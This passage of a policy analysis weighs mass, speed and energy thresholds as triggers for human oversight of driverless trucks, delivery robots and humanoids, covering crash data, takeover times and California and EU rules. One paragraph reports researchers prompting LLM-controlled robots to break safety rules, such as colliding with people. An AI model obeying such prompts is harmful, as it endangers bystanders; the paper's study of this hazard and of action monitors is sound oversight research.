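| 2,000 kg car at 65 mph | 844 kJ | 30.5 kJ | 32.5 mph |

Extra vehicle weight hardly matters to the pedestrian, as with the heavy robots in the DLR tests. The loaded truck is 18 times as heavy as the car but transfers only about 3.5% more energy at the same speed. The car at 65 mph transfers more than six times as much as either truck at 25 mph. A weight trigger would require a human in the slow truck but not in the fast car.

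The striking vehicle's weight matters more to people in another car. They are injured largely by how suddenly their own car changes speed, and a loaded truck changes it almost twice as much as a car does. According to a rule of thumb from the crash researcher Hans Joksch (1993), a driver's chance of dying is proportional to the fourth power of the change in speed, until death is close to certain. By this rule, the loaded truck is nearly 13 times as deadly to the people in the struck car as another car would be at the same speed. Finn's claim is therefore badly wrong about pedestrians but not far off for motorists, although even for motorists the danger rises less than in proportion to weight, and certainly not exponentially.

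The harm to a struck car does not jump when the vehicle hitting it reaches 10,001 pounds. Replacing a striking car with a truck at that threshold adds about 5 mph to the struck car's change of speed, and replacing that truck with a loaded one eight times heavier adds another 6 mph or so. By this measure, nearly half of the extra harm occurs below the threshold. The old ban did not cover a 9,000-pound driverless pickup, although such a pickup would hit a small car almost as hard as a truck just above the threshold.

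### What the crash data add

Crash records broadly agree with the model's predictions for people in cars. *Pounds That Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2014) compared American two-vehicle collisions and found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raised the baseline probability of a death by 47%. In the model, adding 1,000 pounds to one of two 2,000 kg cars increases the other's change of speed by 10%, which raises the risk of death by 47% under the fourth-power rule. The match is this close partly by luck, since real crashes involve cars of different shapes hitting at every angle, but the size of the effect is believable.

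According to the committee's analysis of AB 2286, 83% of the people killed in crashes involving large trucks were not in the truck. The analysis also gives a 2020 death rate of 0.177 per 100 million miles for large trucks and buses, and wrongly calls this higher than the rate of 1.34 for all vehicles. Both rates divide by the miles that all vehicles drove, so together they indicate that trucks and buses were involved in about 13% of road deaths. They don't show whether trucks are more dangerous per mile than cars.

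Speed affects a pedestrian's risk of death more than vehicle weight does. *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (Brian Tefft, 2011) estimated the average risk of death at 10% for an impact at 23 mph, 25% at 32 mph, 50% at 42 mph and 75% at 50 mph. The sample consisted of people hit by cars, vans, pickups and similar vehicles in the 1990s, so it provides little direct evidence about heavy trucks. Still, the risk was five times as high at 42 mph as at 23 mph, and no increase in weight could raise it that much through the energy of the blow alone.

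The shape of a vehicle's front also affects the danger to pedestrians. Wen Hu and colleagues at the IIHS studied nearly 18,000 American pedestrian crashes and reported in 2023 that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches (about 1 metre) high were about 45% more likely to kill than those with low, sloping ones. A high front strikes the trunk or head directly and tends to push a person down instead of up onto the bonnet. Heavy vehicles usually have high fronts, so weight is a rough indicator of this danger. But a tall pickup well below 10,001 pounds also has the dangerous shape, and an engineer who no longer needs to seat a driver could presumably give a heavy vehicle a safer one.

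Weight has two further effects on pedestrians that the energy figures leave out. A wheel that runs over a person presses them against the road with the full load on its tyre. Heavy trucks also generally take longer to stop. Suppose a car and a loaded truck are both doing 40 mph when somebody steps out 23 metres ahead, and both start braking at once. If the car slows by 7 m/s every second, it stops just in time. If the truck slows by only 5 m/s every second, it is still doing about 21 mph when it reaches the pedestrian. Here weight does harm by raising the impact speed, an effect a regulator could measure directly with a stopping-distance test. The results would differ between an empty truck and a full one of the same rated weight, and between good and bad brakes.

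All of this concerns how bad a crash is, not whether a person on board would have prevented it. The committee's figures give only mixed support for the idea that a person would have. In 63% of fatal crashes involving large trucks, the critical event was something, usually another vehicle or a person, in the truck's lane or moving into it. Investigators recorded a driver-related factor, most often speeding, for 32% of the truck drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 55% of the drivers of passenger vehicles. Truck drivers therefore seem relatively careful, which makes them harder for software to outperform, but many of the fatal crashes begin with somebody else's mistake and leave little time to react. The committee thought faster braking by software might prevent some of these collisions, and added that automatic emergency brakes might do the same in a truck with a driver.

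### Robots on the sidewalk

The smallest driverless vehicles on public streets deliver parcels and meals, mostly on sidewalks. Several American states regulate them by weight and speed, but the limits vary widely. The table lists three of these laws as first passed, with weights for an unloaded robot.

| State and year | Weight cap | Sidewalk speed cap | Kinetic energy at both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
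| Virginia, 2017 | 50 lb (23 kg) | 10 mph | 227 J |
| Washington, 2019 | 120 lb (54 kg) | 6 mph | 196 J |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 550 lb (249 kg) | 12 mph | 3,590 J |

Washington allowed robots more than twice as heavy as Virginia did, but their maximum energy was lower because they had to go slower. A legislator comparing only the weight caps would rank the two states' energy limits in the wrong order. Pennsylvania allows 16 times as much energy as Virginia, but an adult who is free to move would absorb only about five times as much. Someone pinned against a wall would absorb the full 16 times as much, and walls are common along sidewalks. Cargo increases the energy in every case.

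These weight caps are safety limits. They don't trigger the human duty, which applies to even the lightest machine. Virginia required someone to monitor the robot at least remotely and take over if it went wrong, and Washington requires an operator who is controlling or monitoring it. Texas's 2019 law, which sets a sidewalk limit of 10 mph but no weight cap, requires only that a human working for the company have the capability to monitor or control the robot, which a person can have while looking at something else.

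A lighter machine doesn't always need less human oversight. Virginia requires a human to monitor a 50-pound delivery robot whenever it operates, even though it moves at jogging pace, while California can eventually allow an 80,000-pound truck to drive with nobody in the cab. The truck must first pass a far longer test, and it will still have remote staff to call on. The most likely reason for the difference is where the two machines travel. The robot shares a narrow pavement with children, wheelchair users and people looking at their phones, while the truck spends most of its time on roads where nobody should be on foot.

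## Which dangers do mass, speed, force and energy miss?

Mass, speed, force and energy describe how hard a machine can hit or squeeze somebody. They are less useful for a machine that holds a knife, carries boiling water or might topple over, and they barely apply to one that does harm by standing still in the road. A legislature could deal with some of these dangers by adding another physical measurement. Others come from what the software makes the machine do, and measuring the machine's physical properties would not reveal them.

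### Blades and edges

A blade can injure at a modest force because it concentrates that force on a tiny area. Haddadin and colleagues cite tests in which a knife pierced bare skin at an average force of 76.5 N, about the weight of an 8 kg dumbbell. ISO's 2006 force limit was almost twice that, at 150 N, and its current limit for pressing slowly on a hand is 140 N. Three layers of typical clothing raised the average piercing force to 173.2 N, so a thick jacket might have protected a worker at the old limit.

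The DLR group thought the 2006 limits were much too strict for blunt contact, but said tools would need even lower limits. A single force threshold therefore cannot suit both blunt contact and tools.

Energy thresholds have the same weakness. For *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) swung a weighted pendulum with a metal tip at pigs' front feet, which stood in for human hands. In 1,080 glancing blows, they found no cuts or abrasions below 0.78 J with a bare metal edge, 1.10 J with a thin sheet and 2.68 J with a wedge. A 1.5 kg weight moving at 1 m/s carries 0.75 J, close to the lowest of these thresholds. Earlier tests by the same group suggest that a head-on blow breaks the skin at less than half the energy of a glancing one. Even 0.78 J may be too high, because a few cuts occurred at the gentlest settings, and the group wants further tests with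 less energy.

ISO's force limit for a brief blow allows an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg to approach a free hand at about 1.4 m/s. At that speed the arm would carry about 9 J, nearly 12 times the energy at which the metal edge began to break skin. ISO's separate pressure limit would rule this out, but only if the engineer knows what the arm is holding. According to Kirschner and colleagues, ISO's 2025 contact data do not cover edges or points.

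The energy needed to break skin also varies greatly with the object's shape. Haddadin and colleagues quoted about 100 J as enough to cause an abrasion, roughly a hundred times the lower values in the pig tests. Kirschner and colleagues point out that injury depends on the energy per unit of area, so a threshold in joules applies only to contact areas similar to the one it was set for.

A simpler rule would name the tool. In a talk reported in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Roberta Nelson Shea, who was in charge of technical compliance at Universal Robots, argued that even a "wimpy" robot needs a guard if it handles a knife, because the application is dangerous however weak the arm is.

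### Heat, chemicals and loads overhead

A machine can also release energy that doesn't come from its own movement. The table compares the kinetic energy of four things moving at 1 m/s, a slow walk, with the energy each could release in another way. The crate is the heaviest load that Agility Robotics' new humanoid robot, the Digit 5, can carry, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

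| Object | Energy of motion at 1 m/s | Energy it could release otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre of boiling water | 0.5 J | 264,000 J of heat, in cooling to body temperature |
| 6 kg battery that stores 1 kilowatt-hour | 3 J | 3,600,000 J, if it discharged completely |
| 50 lb (23 kg) crate held 1.8 m up | 11 J | 400 J, if it fell to the floor |
| 70 kg humanoid, standing | 35 J | 620 J, if it fell over |

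A lawmaker couldn't fix an energy threshold by adding the last column to it, because a joule of heat usually does much less harm than a joule of impact. Drinking a 200 ml cup of tea at 60 °C delivers about 19,000 J to the body without injury, while a blow of a few dozen joules can fracture a skull. The harm depends on how fast the energy arrives and how much of the body it reaches. A pan of boiling water that tips over a child causes injury because it delivers its heat within seconds.

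Mass, speed, force and energy fit chemical hazards even less well, because the danger of a substance such as drain cleaner isn't measured in joules. Regulators usually list the dangerous loads instead, as California does for driverless trucks.

Dropped loads are easier to express as energy, because the calculation needs only the weight and the height. A weight threshold based on the empty robot would leave out the load. Dropped loads may also be fairly common. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, Wen (2026) collected 126 events in which a humanoid put somebody at risk, and 11 involved a dropped object or tool. The events came from research papers, industrial demonstrations and online videos. They are not injury records, and videos probably overrepresent whatever looks dramatic.

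### A robot that falls over

Most industrial robots stay put when the power goes off. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing, and when it fails, its own weight does the damage. If the centre of mass of a 70 kg humanoid drops by 0.9 m, the fall releases

energy = mass × gravity × height = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 J,

even if the robot was standing still a second earlier.

A person under a falling robot would not absorb all of its energy. Suppose the robot topples like a stiff, uniform pole 1.8 m long, pivoting at its feet, and its top strikes the head of someone crouching, 1 m above the floor. By then the centre of mass has dropped 0.4 m, the top is moving at about 4.9 m/s, and the effective mass at the top is a third of the robot's total, or 23 kg. A 4.4 kg head that is free to recoil would absorb about 44 J. Some cadaver skulls have fractured at lower energies, so the blow might well break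 a skull. A real robot could soften the blow by bending its knees or putting out its arms, but someone trapped between the robot and the floor could absorb much more than 44 J.

Falls onto people were the largest category in Wen's collection, with 18 of the 126 events. In the videos, a typical fall took about 1.2 seconds from the first slip of a foot to the loss of balance.

Emergency stops also need rethinking for walking robots. Cutting the power normally makes a fixed arm safe, but Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that it will make a walking humanoid fall, which may be worse than the hazard that prompted the stop. Agility addresses this by having the Digit 5 stop or sit down when people come close. Sitting seems sensible because the robot loses most of its height in a controlled way, while its motors still have power.

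Padding may also help. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes fall tests of the PM01 humanoid. Padding cut the area of the robot's surface under more than 1,000 N/cm² of pressure from 674.8 to 142.6 cm², but the pressure on the remaining area was still several times ISO's limits for human skin. The tests measured how well the robot survived hitting the ground, so they don't show how a person hit by the falling robot would fare.

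No finished safety standard covers this hazard in factories. According to the proposal for such a standard, available from the British trade association MTA, ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, its standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of moving around, and its standard for service robots excludes industrial sites.

A first committee draft of the new standard, ISO 25785-1, is under consultation, according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out hazards from loads such as molten metal and acids. A separate second part will cover how to install these robots safely for a particular job. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* shows that a project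 to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* says the company is among those helping to write the standard. Agility has experience that few others have, but it also has a commercial interest in what the text requires.

According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication in mid-2028. Humanoids may be working without safety barriers before then. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects them to start within 18 months, or by about April 2028, and the Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to do so already. For homes and shops, ISO's *Safety requirements for service robots* is further along, with a final draft awaiting approval.

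### The wrong action at low speed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then set off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres). The California Assembly Committee on Transportation reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused a video of the crash before the point where the dragging began.

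The taxi had no kinetic energy once it stopped, and it was an ordinary passenger car. Any weight threshold low enough to cover it would also cover nearly every other car on the road. The danger was that it then moved while somebody was underneath, presumably because its software had not recognised the situation. A person looking through its cameras during the pause might have recognised it. A weight trigger would therefore have missed a case in which a supervisor could plausibly have prevented some of the injuries.

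A machine can cause a crash by slowing down. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes that companies reported to the DMV between 2018 and 2022. The federal road-safety agency NHTSA investigated Cruise over complaints that its cars braked hard for no good reason and caused several such collisions. It closed the case in August 2024, after a software recall. Hard braking lowers a car's speed and kinetic energy, so both measures fall while the risk of being hit from behind rises.

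California's 2026 rules address this with a physical threshold based on how the vehicle behaves. During testing, companies must report every time a vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s by braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. These reports might reveal a software fault that the vehicle's weight and top speed could not, although some will describe justified braking, such as when a child runs into the road.

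### Many machines failing at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights. Cars operated by Waymo, which runs the city's largest driverless taxi service, stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally.

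Those stops add up to at least 53 hours of stationary cars. The committee mentions no injuries, but a blocked street can delay an ambulance or a fire engine, and such delays are worse during a power cut. A threshold for individual vehicles would miss this danger, since each car on its own was about as harmless as a parked one.

All the cars ran similar software and met the same problem on the same evening. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars each need ten minutes of human help once in 1,000 hours. If the causes are unrelated, about one car an hour will call for help, and a single remote assistant can cope easily. If one cause stops all the cars together, the same assistant faces 167 hours of work, even though the average failure rate could be the same.

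A shared fault can also be tiny. In October 2021, a test vehicle belonging to Pony.ai, another driverless car company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Its software had treated a rounding error as an error in the vehicle's position, so the driving system shut itself off less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. The recall covered three vehicles, but in a fleet of thousands the same faulty code would have been in every car.

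Since July 2026, California has required autonomous vehicle companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. They must also report when a vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and a human has to move it, and whether several got stuck at once. A trigger for the hazard of many vehicles getting stuck at once would probably have to count the vehicles that share a software version, much as the EU's Digital Services Act counts a platform's users.

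### Software that chooses the action

Some newer robots take instructions from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Perlo and colleagues warn that these robots inherit the models' weaknesses. Researchers have shown that prompts can make such models break their safety rules, including when the models control some commercially available robots, among them four-legged ones. A malicious user might direct such a robot to collide with someone or set off an explosive.

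Accidents can happen in much the same way. A model may misidentify an object and then make a reasonable plan based on the mistake. If a 5 kg household robot mistakes a bottle of bleach for lemonade and hands it to a guest, it moves slowly and uses very little force. To cause such accidents, a robot only needs to be strong enough to lift a bottle or turn the knob of a gas cooker.

A software update can also change what a robot does without changing its weight, so a lawmaker would need to measure what the software can do and how reliably it does it.

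The evidence for this hazard comes mainly from demonstrations, so nobody can say how often it will injure people. Demonstrations can also make robots look safer than they are. Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit told Koetsier that a polished video shows only what a robot does in good conditions, whereas homes have children, pets, clutter and changing light. Cass estimates that humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless car companies in collecting data on rare situations. iMerit's business is preparing such data, so the estimate calls for some caution, but the point about demonstrations is sound.

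### Children and frail people

The same blow hurts some people much more than others. ISO's pain limits are based on healthy adults, and Haddadin and colleagues note that parts of their evaluation apply to average men. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (2022), Paez-Granados and Billard drove a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 m/s, a gentle running speed. They estimated the child's risk of serious injury at 14% for the head, 20% for the neck and 50% for the chest. The adult's main risk from the blow itself was a broken shin, at 33%.

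The robot had the same mass, speed and kinetic energy in both cases. It struck the adult's leg but reached the child's vital organs, so a threshold that tolerates a broken shin might permit a fatal chest injury. The tests also help show what happens after the first blow, which the DLR group had left open. Both dummies were at risk of severe head injuries when they fell.

Here a physical measure can still help a lot if lawmakers choose the right value. Paez-Granados and Billard found that keeping impact speeds below 1.5 m/s reduced the injury risks to under 5%. A lower speed also gives people more time to step aside. The sidewalk speed caps in Virginia, Washington and Pennsylvania range from about 2.7 to 5.4 m/s, well above 1.5 m/s, though delivery robots differ in weight and shape from the robot tested.

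### What the injury records show

A list of overlooked dangers gives a slanted picture because it leaves out how often each one injures people. The available injury records support physical thresholds more than such a list would suggest. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites data from OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, in which severe finger injuries, including amputations, are common in accidents with stationary robots. Pinching and pinning are among the most frequent causes, and trapped body parts also dominated the United Auto Workers report. Force, speed and mass all affect how badly a robot crushes or strikes a person, so legal thresholds based on them would at least be relevant to most of these injuries.

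But the records describe the robots of the past, most of which worked in factories. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. The paper attributes this mainly to manufacturers using 89% of industrial robots. By its figures, however, manufacturing robots had about three times as many accidents per robot as the others, which suggests that their share of robots isn't the whole explanation. Heavy arms doing fast, repetitive work may be part of the reason. Mass and force work best as proxies for danger in such machines, which have little in common with a delivery robot or a humanoid in a kitchen.

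Wen's collection gives some indication of how the pattern may change. Falls onto people, blows from an arm, torso or leg, and crushing at handovers account for 55 of the 126 humanoid events, or 44%. The others include dropped objects, tool injuries, power faults and people who were only startled. The figure counts hazardous events, not injuries, so it is a poor guide to how many people each hazard will injure.

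Regulators' data has also been incomplete. Until California changed its rules in April 2026, the DMV learned about stuck driverless cars only from social media and news reports. Crash statistics would not have included the 1,593 stops during the blackout or an ambulance delayed by them.

The choice of measure matters a great deal even for crushing injuries, which dominate the records. A gripper can trap and break a finger while the arm behind it is hardly moving. A threshold based on gripping force could trigger oversight of that machine, but one based on weight or kinetic energy would probably miss it.

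## What can a human overseer do about a fast machine?

Even if a trigger applies to the right machine, the overseer can prevent an injury only if there is time to act. That time ranges from a few thousandths of a second in a collision to minutes or hours when a vehicle has stopped in a bad place. Machines that exceed speed and energy thresholds tend to leave the least time.

### Two time budgets

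The spring model of a collision gives the duration of a blow as well as its force. The force peaks when the spring is fully compressed, which takes a quarter of one full oscillation:

time to peak force = (π/2) × √(μ/k),

where μ is the reduced mass and k the stiffness of the body part. For an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg that hits a chest free to recoil, μ is 8 kg and k is 25,000 N/m, so the force peaks after about 28 milliseconds. For a forehead, with ISO's stiffness and effective mass, the time is about 7 milliseconds. Speed does not appear in the formula, because a faster arm compresses the body further in the same time.

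A person needs about 200 milliseconds to react even to a simple signal they are expecting, so no supervisor can soften a blow that ends sooner. If a 1,000 kg machine pins someone's chest against a wall, the squeeze first peaks after about 0.3 seconds, which still leaves almost no time to press a stop button. But if the motors keep pushing, the squeeze continues, and a person nearby can cut it short.

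Before contact, the time an overseer has to act depends on distance. Suppose it takes two seconds for the video to reach a remote driver, for the driver to notice the danger and for a braking command to get back to the vehicle. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s), the vehicle covers 22 metres in that time, and braking at 7 m/s² adds another 9 metres. If somebody steps out 20 metres ahead, the vehicle hits them at full speed. An automatic brake that responds in 0.2 seconds stops the vehicle after about 11 metres.

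| Machine | Distance covered in 2 seconds (remote human) | Distance covered in 0.2 seconds (automatic brake) |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf carrier at 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.02 m |
| Robot arm at 0.63 m/s | 1.3 m | 0.13 m |
| Delivery robot at 6 mph | 5.4 m | 0.5 m |
| Driverless car at 25 mph | 22 m | 2.2 m |
| Driverless truck at 65 mph | 58 m | 5.8 m |

Both delays are assumptions, but moderate changes to them would not close the gap. The shelf carrier's supervisor has plenty of time to intervene, although the carrier hardly needs supervision in a locked hall.

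The California Assembly Committee on Transportation cited a federal study in which automatic emergency braking reduced injury collisions by 54%. The vehicles had human drivers, so the result suggests that even a person already at the wheel often reacts too slowly.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of people who had to take control back from an automated car. The average time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. People were slower when they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the car warned them with a sound or vibration.

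At 65 mph, a truck covers 78 metres in 2.7 seconds. The slowest drivers matter more than the average, because a law that relies on human takeover depends on everyone who might be in the seat. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a motorway simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, the slowest driver would have travelled half a mile before taking over.

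People who feel no urgency may choose to take their time, so the longest response times are poor evidence of how quickly people react in emergencies. But simulators can make drivers seem better at responding than they are, because drivers know that the experimenters will eventually test them. These studies usually record when a driver first steers, brakes or switches off the automation, which may be some time before the driver understands the traffic well enough to respond correctly.

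### Driving from a distance

A remote driver has the same reaction time plus the network delay. Neumeier and colleagues (2019), in *Teleoperation*, had 28 people drive in a simulator with different delays between their actions and the picture. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to worsen their driving and lower their confidence in remote driving.

In 300 milliseconds, a vehicle travelling at 25 mph moves 3.4 metres, roughly the width of a traffic lane, while one at walking pace moves less than half a metre. Remote driving therefore seems reasonable for getting a stuck car around a parked lorry, but much less so for avoiding a pedestrian when the car is moving at normal speed.

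The link can also fail. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) requires manufacturers of driverless vehicles to monitor the connection continuously, use a backup network and explain what the vehicle will do if the connection weakens or drops. The certification covers the quality of the link in some detail but sets no maximum delay, so a company could presumably satisfy it with a connection that is dependable but too slow for driving.

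### Watching for something that rarely happens

Reaction times apply only if the overseer is paying attention. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed about one double jump in six in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that.

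*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports a similar decline among people watching a simulated road, which is much less dull than a dial. Participants watched for hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect.

Overseers become less attentive as machines become more reliable. If a machine needs human intervention once in 1,000 hours, a person who watches it eight hours a day will wait about 125 shifts, or roughly six months, between emergencies. Both experiments presented hazards far more often than that, so they may underestimate how inattentive a real overseer becomes.

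The best-known failure of this kind happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car with a safety operator in the driver's seat killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to federal investigators, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator was looking at a phone until about one second before impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to stop or swerve. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving, which left the operator as the main safeguard.

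### How many machines one person can supervise

A company saves little on wages if every driverless vehicle has its own remote driver, so the number of machines per person matters commercially as well as for safety. Roboticists often estimate an upper limit as

machines per person = 1 + (time a machine runs unaided / time it then needs help).

Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, wrote in 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2–4% of the time. At those rates, the formula gives a limit of 25 to 50 cars per person. Cruise reported having about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Each assistant would therefore have been busy for 30–80% of a shift.

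Spare capacity is necessary because several cars can need help at once. If 20 cars each independently need help 3% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 12% of the time. Sharing staff across a larger fleet helps a great deal. At the same ratio of one assistant per 20 cars, 50 assistants serving 1,000 cars would almost never all be busy. But this holds only when cars need help for unrelated reasons, which was not the case in the San Francisco blackout.

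These ratios apply to cars that can stop and wait. One person can advise 20 stationary cars in turn, but cannot watch 20 moving ones closely enough to prevent a collision. A law that sets a ratio therefore has to specify the person's job. The last draft of California's testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (California DMV, 2026), set no ratio for remote assistants and instead required companies to describe how they assign requests and how they decide how many staff to keep available. This is sensible while ratios are changing quickly, provided that the department checks the descriptions against actual waiting times.

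### Matching the overseer to the time available

The evidence supports different forms of oversight for different time scales:

| Time before harm | What can act in time | What a human can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds, after contact | Built-in limits on force and speed, padding | Choosing and testing the limits beforehand |
| Up to about two seconds | Automatic braking or stopping | Reviewing false alarms and missed hazards |
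| Several seconds | An attentive driver on board, or a remote driver with a short delay | Steering and braking |
| Minutes, with the machine stopped | A remote assistant | Working out what has happened and what to do next |
| Hours or days, before the job starts | A person who approves tasks and places | Refusing unsuitable ones |

The boundaries are approximate, because an alert driver can brake in under two seconds while a distracted one may need ten. A remote driver can also meet shorter deadlines if the vehicle moves slowly enough, which is one reason to set a low speed limit for remote driving.

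A law can also give the overseer time by making the machine wait. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had stopped first. If it had needed a human's permission to move again after any collision, the overseer would not have had to react quickly. Such a rule would leave some cars blocking traffic after minor bumps, and it would need an exception for dangers such as fire. Even so, it makes far better use of a remote human than asking them to prevent the first impact.

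Prior approval works best for whole tasks and places. If a household robot needed approval for each of 400 small actions an hour, its overseer would have nine seconds per action and would probably soon approve everything. Approving "clear the table, but don't touch the stove" takes one decision.

Approving an action in advance can't deal with problems that arise while the machine carries it out, however. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a software layer that checks a robot's proposed actions, monitors them while they run and lets a human override them. In 1,000 randomised simulations, it blocked 96% of unauthorised actions. Other systems that checked actions in advance blocked about as many, but they detected none of the problems that arose during execution, while the new layer detected 61%. When conditions drifted during a task, the layer reduced the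 share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22%.

The researchers designed these simulations themselves, and a real kitchen would be harder. The simulations still support combining approval beforehand with automatic monitoring during the task, but they don't show how well a human would use the override.

### What California asks of remote staff

California's 2026 rules are much stricter for remote drivers than for remote assistants. A remote driver needs three years of licensed driving, a nearly clean record, the right class of licence for the vehicle and training for each type of task. An assistant needs a valid licence and training. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation reports that a foreign licence counts, so companies may run remote operations from abroad. Distance usually adds delay, which could matter a lot for remote driving but matters little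 when an assistant advises a stationary car.

Both groups must be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. The California DMV draft specifies a stop in the vehicle's "current travel path", which on a highway could mean stopping in a lane with traffic coming up behind. Stopping the vehicle is useful if it is about to do something more dangerous, but it isn't always safe.

The rules also address fatigue. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, the same limit as for truckers on board. Remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, although taxi drivers in California do. The draft required companies to assess the risk of fatigue among remote drivers, but not among assistants. An 11-hour limit may prevent exhaustion, but it does little about the lapses of attention that Mackworth found within half an hour. Frequent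 breaks or changes of task would probably help more with those.

The draft expected test drivers inside the vehicle to monitor the road and be able to take over "immediately". Their training had to suit the maturity of the technology and include practice in recovering from dangerous situations. Such drivers should do better than the ordinary motorists in most takeover studies, but the Tempe operator was also a trained employee.

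California requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, through staff who know the vehicle's situation. A car at 25 mph travels 335 metres in that time, so the duty is for vehicles that have already stopped, and it sets no deadline for moving them. For danger zones, Sierra Daily News reported that companies must direct their vehicles to leave an area within two minutes of an emergency order.

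### What the EU asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article sets no response time.

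An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for built-in limits that the system cannot override, where appropriate, and for overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a fast robot, built-in limits are likely to prevent more injuries than a stop button.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Companies that sell the first unit of a model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as they don't significantly change the design. This could give robot makers a reason to rush products to market.

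The same regulation removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14, which already excluded motor vehicles and drones. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. That was probably the intention, but how well the protection works will depend on wording the Commission has yet to adopt.

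The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 according to the Northern Ireland Assembly, requires autonomous mobile machines to alert the supervisor to dangerous situations. The supervisor may start or stop the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position. A remote human can realistically do this job because the machine alerts them when they are needed and they don't have to drive it continuously.

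Neither EU law makes human oversight depend on a machine's weight or speed. Under the AI Act, the duty depends partly on whether the AI performs a safety function or could endanger people if it failed. This test is closer to the cause of the harm than weight is, but harder for an outsider to check.

### Why a human on board may still be useful

Slow human reactions weaken the argument for keeping a person in the cab to brake in an emergency, but much of a driver's work happens after the vehicle has stopped. The strongest example is fire, which a remote assistant may see on a camera but cannot put out. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation cited an estimate of 212,500 vehicle fires in the US in 2018, which killed 560 civilians. Fires in large trucks were deadlier on average than other vehicle fires, and tyres were a major factor.

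Breakdowns also require physical work. American rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway to put out warning triangles or other signals within ten minutes. Flashing lights on the cab could replace some of this work, and a roadside crew could do the rest if it were close enough. A person on board is most useful on remote roads, where a crew might take an hour to arrive.

Emergency workers need someone who can understand unusual instructions. The committee described one driverless car that left a police stop and drove several hundred feet at night without headlights. At least five others stood still for hours until someone physically removed them. Remote staff and the 30-second line should handle many such cases, but unlike a driver at the scene, they depend on a working connection.

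Finally, a human driver can be held responsible. California police can now issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer must pass it to the state within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer reports a danger of injury. According to the committee, the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, lose their licence.

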